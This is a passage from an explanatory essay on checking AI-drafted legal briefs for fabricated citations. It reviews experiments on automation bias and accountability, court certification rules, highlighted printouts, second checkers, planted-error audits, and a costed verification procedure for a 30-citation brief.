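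Shaw and Nave tested incentives in their third puzzle experiment, with 450 people recruited online. A computer assigned 238 of them to earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback. As before, the researchers secretly set the chatbot to give wrong answers to some puzzles.

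| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The second and third rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Rewarded participants rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, unlike the high-school students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations. The rewarded participants' *d′*, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group.

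They still followed wrong advice more often than not. They also improved by 22 points on the puzzle without a chatbot, so probably much of the benefit came from working harder on every puzzle rather than from watching the chatbot. Because everyone who got the bonus also got the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

For professionals, the feedback may matter more than the money, because they already have far more than 20 cents at stake but lack quick feedback. Participants learned of a mistake within seconds and then had another puzzle to try, while a lawyer may not learn of a false citation for months, if ever. Like the experiment with the 30-second limit, this one doesn't show whether people would open a source.

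### Answering for one's work, before and after

Fines punish people for work they have already finished, but older experiments suggest that accountability does more good if people expect it before they start. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder case, varying the order. People who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, while those told before reading that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence didn't help, presumably because they had already formed an impression.

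Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with automated aids in 2000, using a flight simulation with students. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than those who did not. An earlier study of professional pilots by the same group offered less support for imposing accountability from outside. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not created that feeling.

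In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability after a decision often makes people defend what they have already done. Some lawyers have reacted this way, including one described by the law firm Ropes & Gray who denied that AI had played a part in a filing and later admitted that she had "misled the Court". The lawyer in Choe-Groves' case instead told his opponents and then the court when he found errors in his AI-written brief. He had edited it by jumping between sections, missed a page, and never read the whole document through. Choe-Groves declined to sanction him and warned him about future mistakes.

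Leniency for prompt disclosure seems sensible, because lawyers have less reason to come forward if they expect the same fine either way. But it affects what lawyers do after they find an error. A rule requiring them to show their sources before filing is closer to what worked in the experiments.

### Certifying that someone has checked

Many courts now require written assurance that citations have been checked. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania began requiring litigants to identify AI-written portions, name the tools and certify that they had checked every citation, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. A year later the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited", the UNC Law Library reported.

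The Florida wording is better for shared work because it applies no matter which tool the drafter used. A rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use would have done little in the State Farm case, since the K&L Gates lawyers did not know there was any AI to disclose. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist, told Michigan Public that disclosure rules will soon become useless because AI is spreading into nearly all the software lawyers use, so every document will need the same label.

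Both rules require a signature but no proof that the lawyer checked. A lawyer can sign without opening the cited cases, and many effectively have, because signing a federal court filing already certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. A new form may remind an honest lawyer to check, and it makes a false assurance easier to punish. No published study seems to have compared filings before and after such a rule.

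Research on signatures gives little reason for optimism. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the next year over fabricated data in one of its experiments.

### Printouts with the passage marked

A Texas lawyer quoted by 404 Media adopted a stricter rule after his law clerk used AI to draft a response and he read it without thoroughly examining the cases. He banned his staff from using AI and required anyone who drafts a document to give him a printout of every case cited, with the passages relied on highlighted.

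The second rule is more useful because the lawyer can't easily tell whether staff are obeying the ban, but he can see at once whether a printout is missing. The drafter can't download a nonexistent case from a legal database or highlight an invented quotation in a real one. The lawyer can compare a marked passage with the brief in about a minute, while finding the passage himself might take five.

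The printout has to come from a database or another original source. When a court ordered Steven Schwartz's firm to produce the cases it had cited, the firm handed over text that ChatGPT had written. A marked passage can mislead if the court qualifies it on the next page, and a drafter in a hurry could search for a promising phrase and highlight it without reading the passage. Nobody seems to have tested the method in an experiment, so support for it rests on reasoning alone. The method requires proof that somebody found the source, and fairly good proof that somebody looked at the relevant page.

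### A named second checker

Naming one person to check the citations makes it clear whose job it is, but adding a second may bring back some of the uncertainty. In 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid had failed to announce.

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a child receives it. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. They reported in 2021 that nurses usually followed the rule, but that the second nurse rarely worked independently. For example, she might hear the calculated dose from her colleague and then confirm it. These dependent double-checks did little to reduce errors compared with a single check.

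A 2023 study by Dietlind Cymek and colleagues suggests that attention can be the problem. People inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, and people working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups spent about the same amount of time looking.

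A second lawyer should start from the citations rather than the first lawyer's marks. If each independently finds 80% of the errors, together they find 96%. If the second only confirms what the first has marked, the total may stay close to 80%. The Alabama court now requires a signature on Hall's filings to identify who is responsible, but the signer doesn't have to show any independent work.

### Planting errors on purpose

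Airports test their baggage screeners while they work. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Whether or not the screener flags it, the software then displays a message that it was a test, and it records any miss. A firm could do the same by adding a nonexistent case to an occasional draft and seeing whether anyone removes it.

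Such audits measure whether checks succeed, which signatures and printouts cannot do. They also let people encounter errors more often and give them the quick feedback that lawyers lack. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made volunteers better at finding rare targets in images afterwards. No comparable study of lawyers or researchers seems to exist.

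In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although checkpoints had used projected images for years. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they don't prove that projection fails. But they do show that good scores on projected images didn't guarantee a secure airport. Similarly, a lawyer who learns to spot nonexistent cases may still miss a real case that a chatbot has misdescribed.

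A firm would also have to plant enough errors to measure how often its lawyers catch them. If they catch 45 of 50, their true success rate probably lies between about 79% and 96%. The firm would also need software that blocks the filing until somebody has removed the planted case, or a false citation from the audit could reach a judge.

### A filing procedure for 30 citations

These methods can work together. Suppose an assistant used a chatbot to draft the 30-citation brief from the earlier example. The draft contains five errors: two cases that don't exist, an invented quotation attributed to a real case, a real case about an unrelated subject, and an accurate quotation that the court qualifies a page later. The assistant deletes any citation that fails a check. The times are estimates.

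| Step | Minutes | What it catches | What it leaves as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant finds each case in a legal database and saves it | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | The two nonexistent cases | 28 saved decisions |
| The assistant marks the passage that supports each citation | 28 × 4.5 = 126 | The invented quotation and the unrelated case | 26 marked passages |
| The lawyer compares each marked passage with the brief | 26 × 1 = 26 | Any passage the assistant marked carelessly | Initials beside each passage |
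| A second lawyer picks five cases at random and reads around the quotations in unmarked copies | 5 × 6 = 30 | The qualified quotation, with a chance of 5 in 26, or 19% | A note on each of the five |
| The lawyer signs | 1 | Nothing | A signature |

The procedure takes 198 minutes, or $990 if everyone's time is worth $300 an hour. The first step takes 15 minutes and catches two of the five errors, including the kind courts punish most readily. An automatic checker built for legal citations could shorten this step further. The second step takes up most of the 198 minutes and is the reading a lawyer would have done if she had found the cases herself.

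The qualified quotation will probably survive. The second lawyer could improve the odds by choosing the five cases most important to the argument instead of five at random, though the assistant might then prepare those more carefully than the rest. Mixing important and random cases would make the choice harder to predict.

A lawyer who practises alone has no assistant to mark passages and no colleague for the fourth step. She can still do the first two steps herself, and unlike the lawyers at K&L Gates, she knows whether the brief began with a chatbot.
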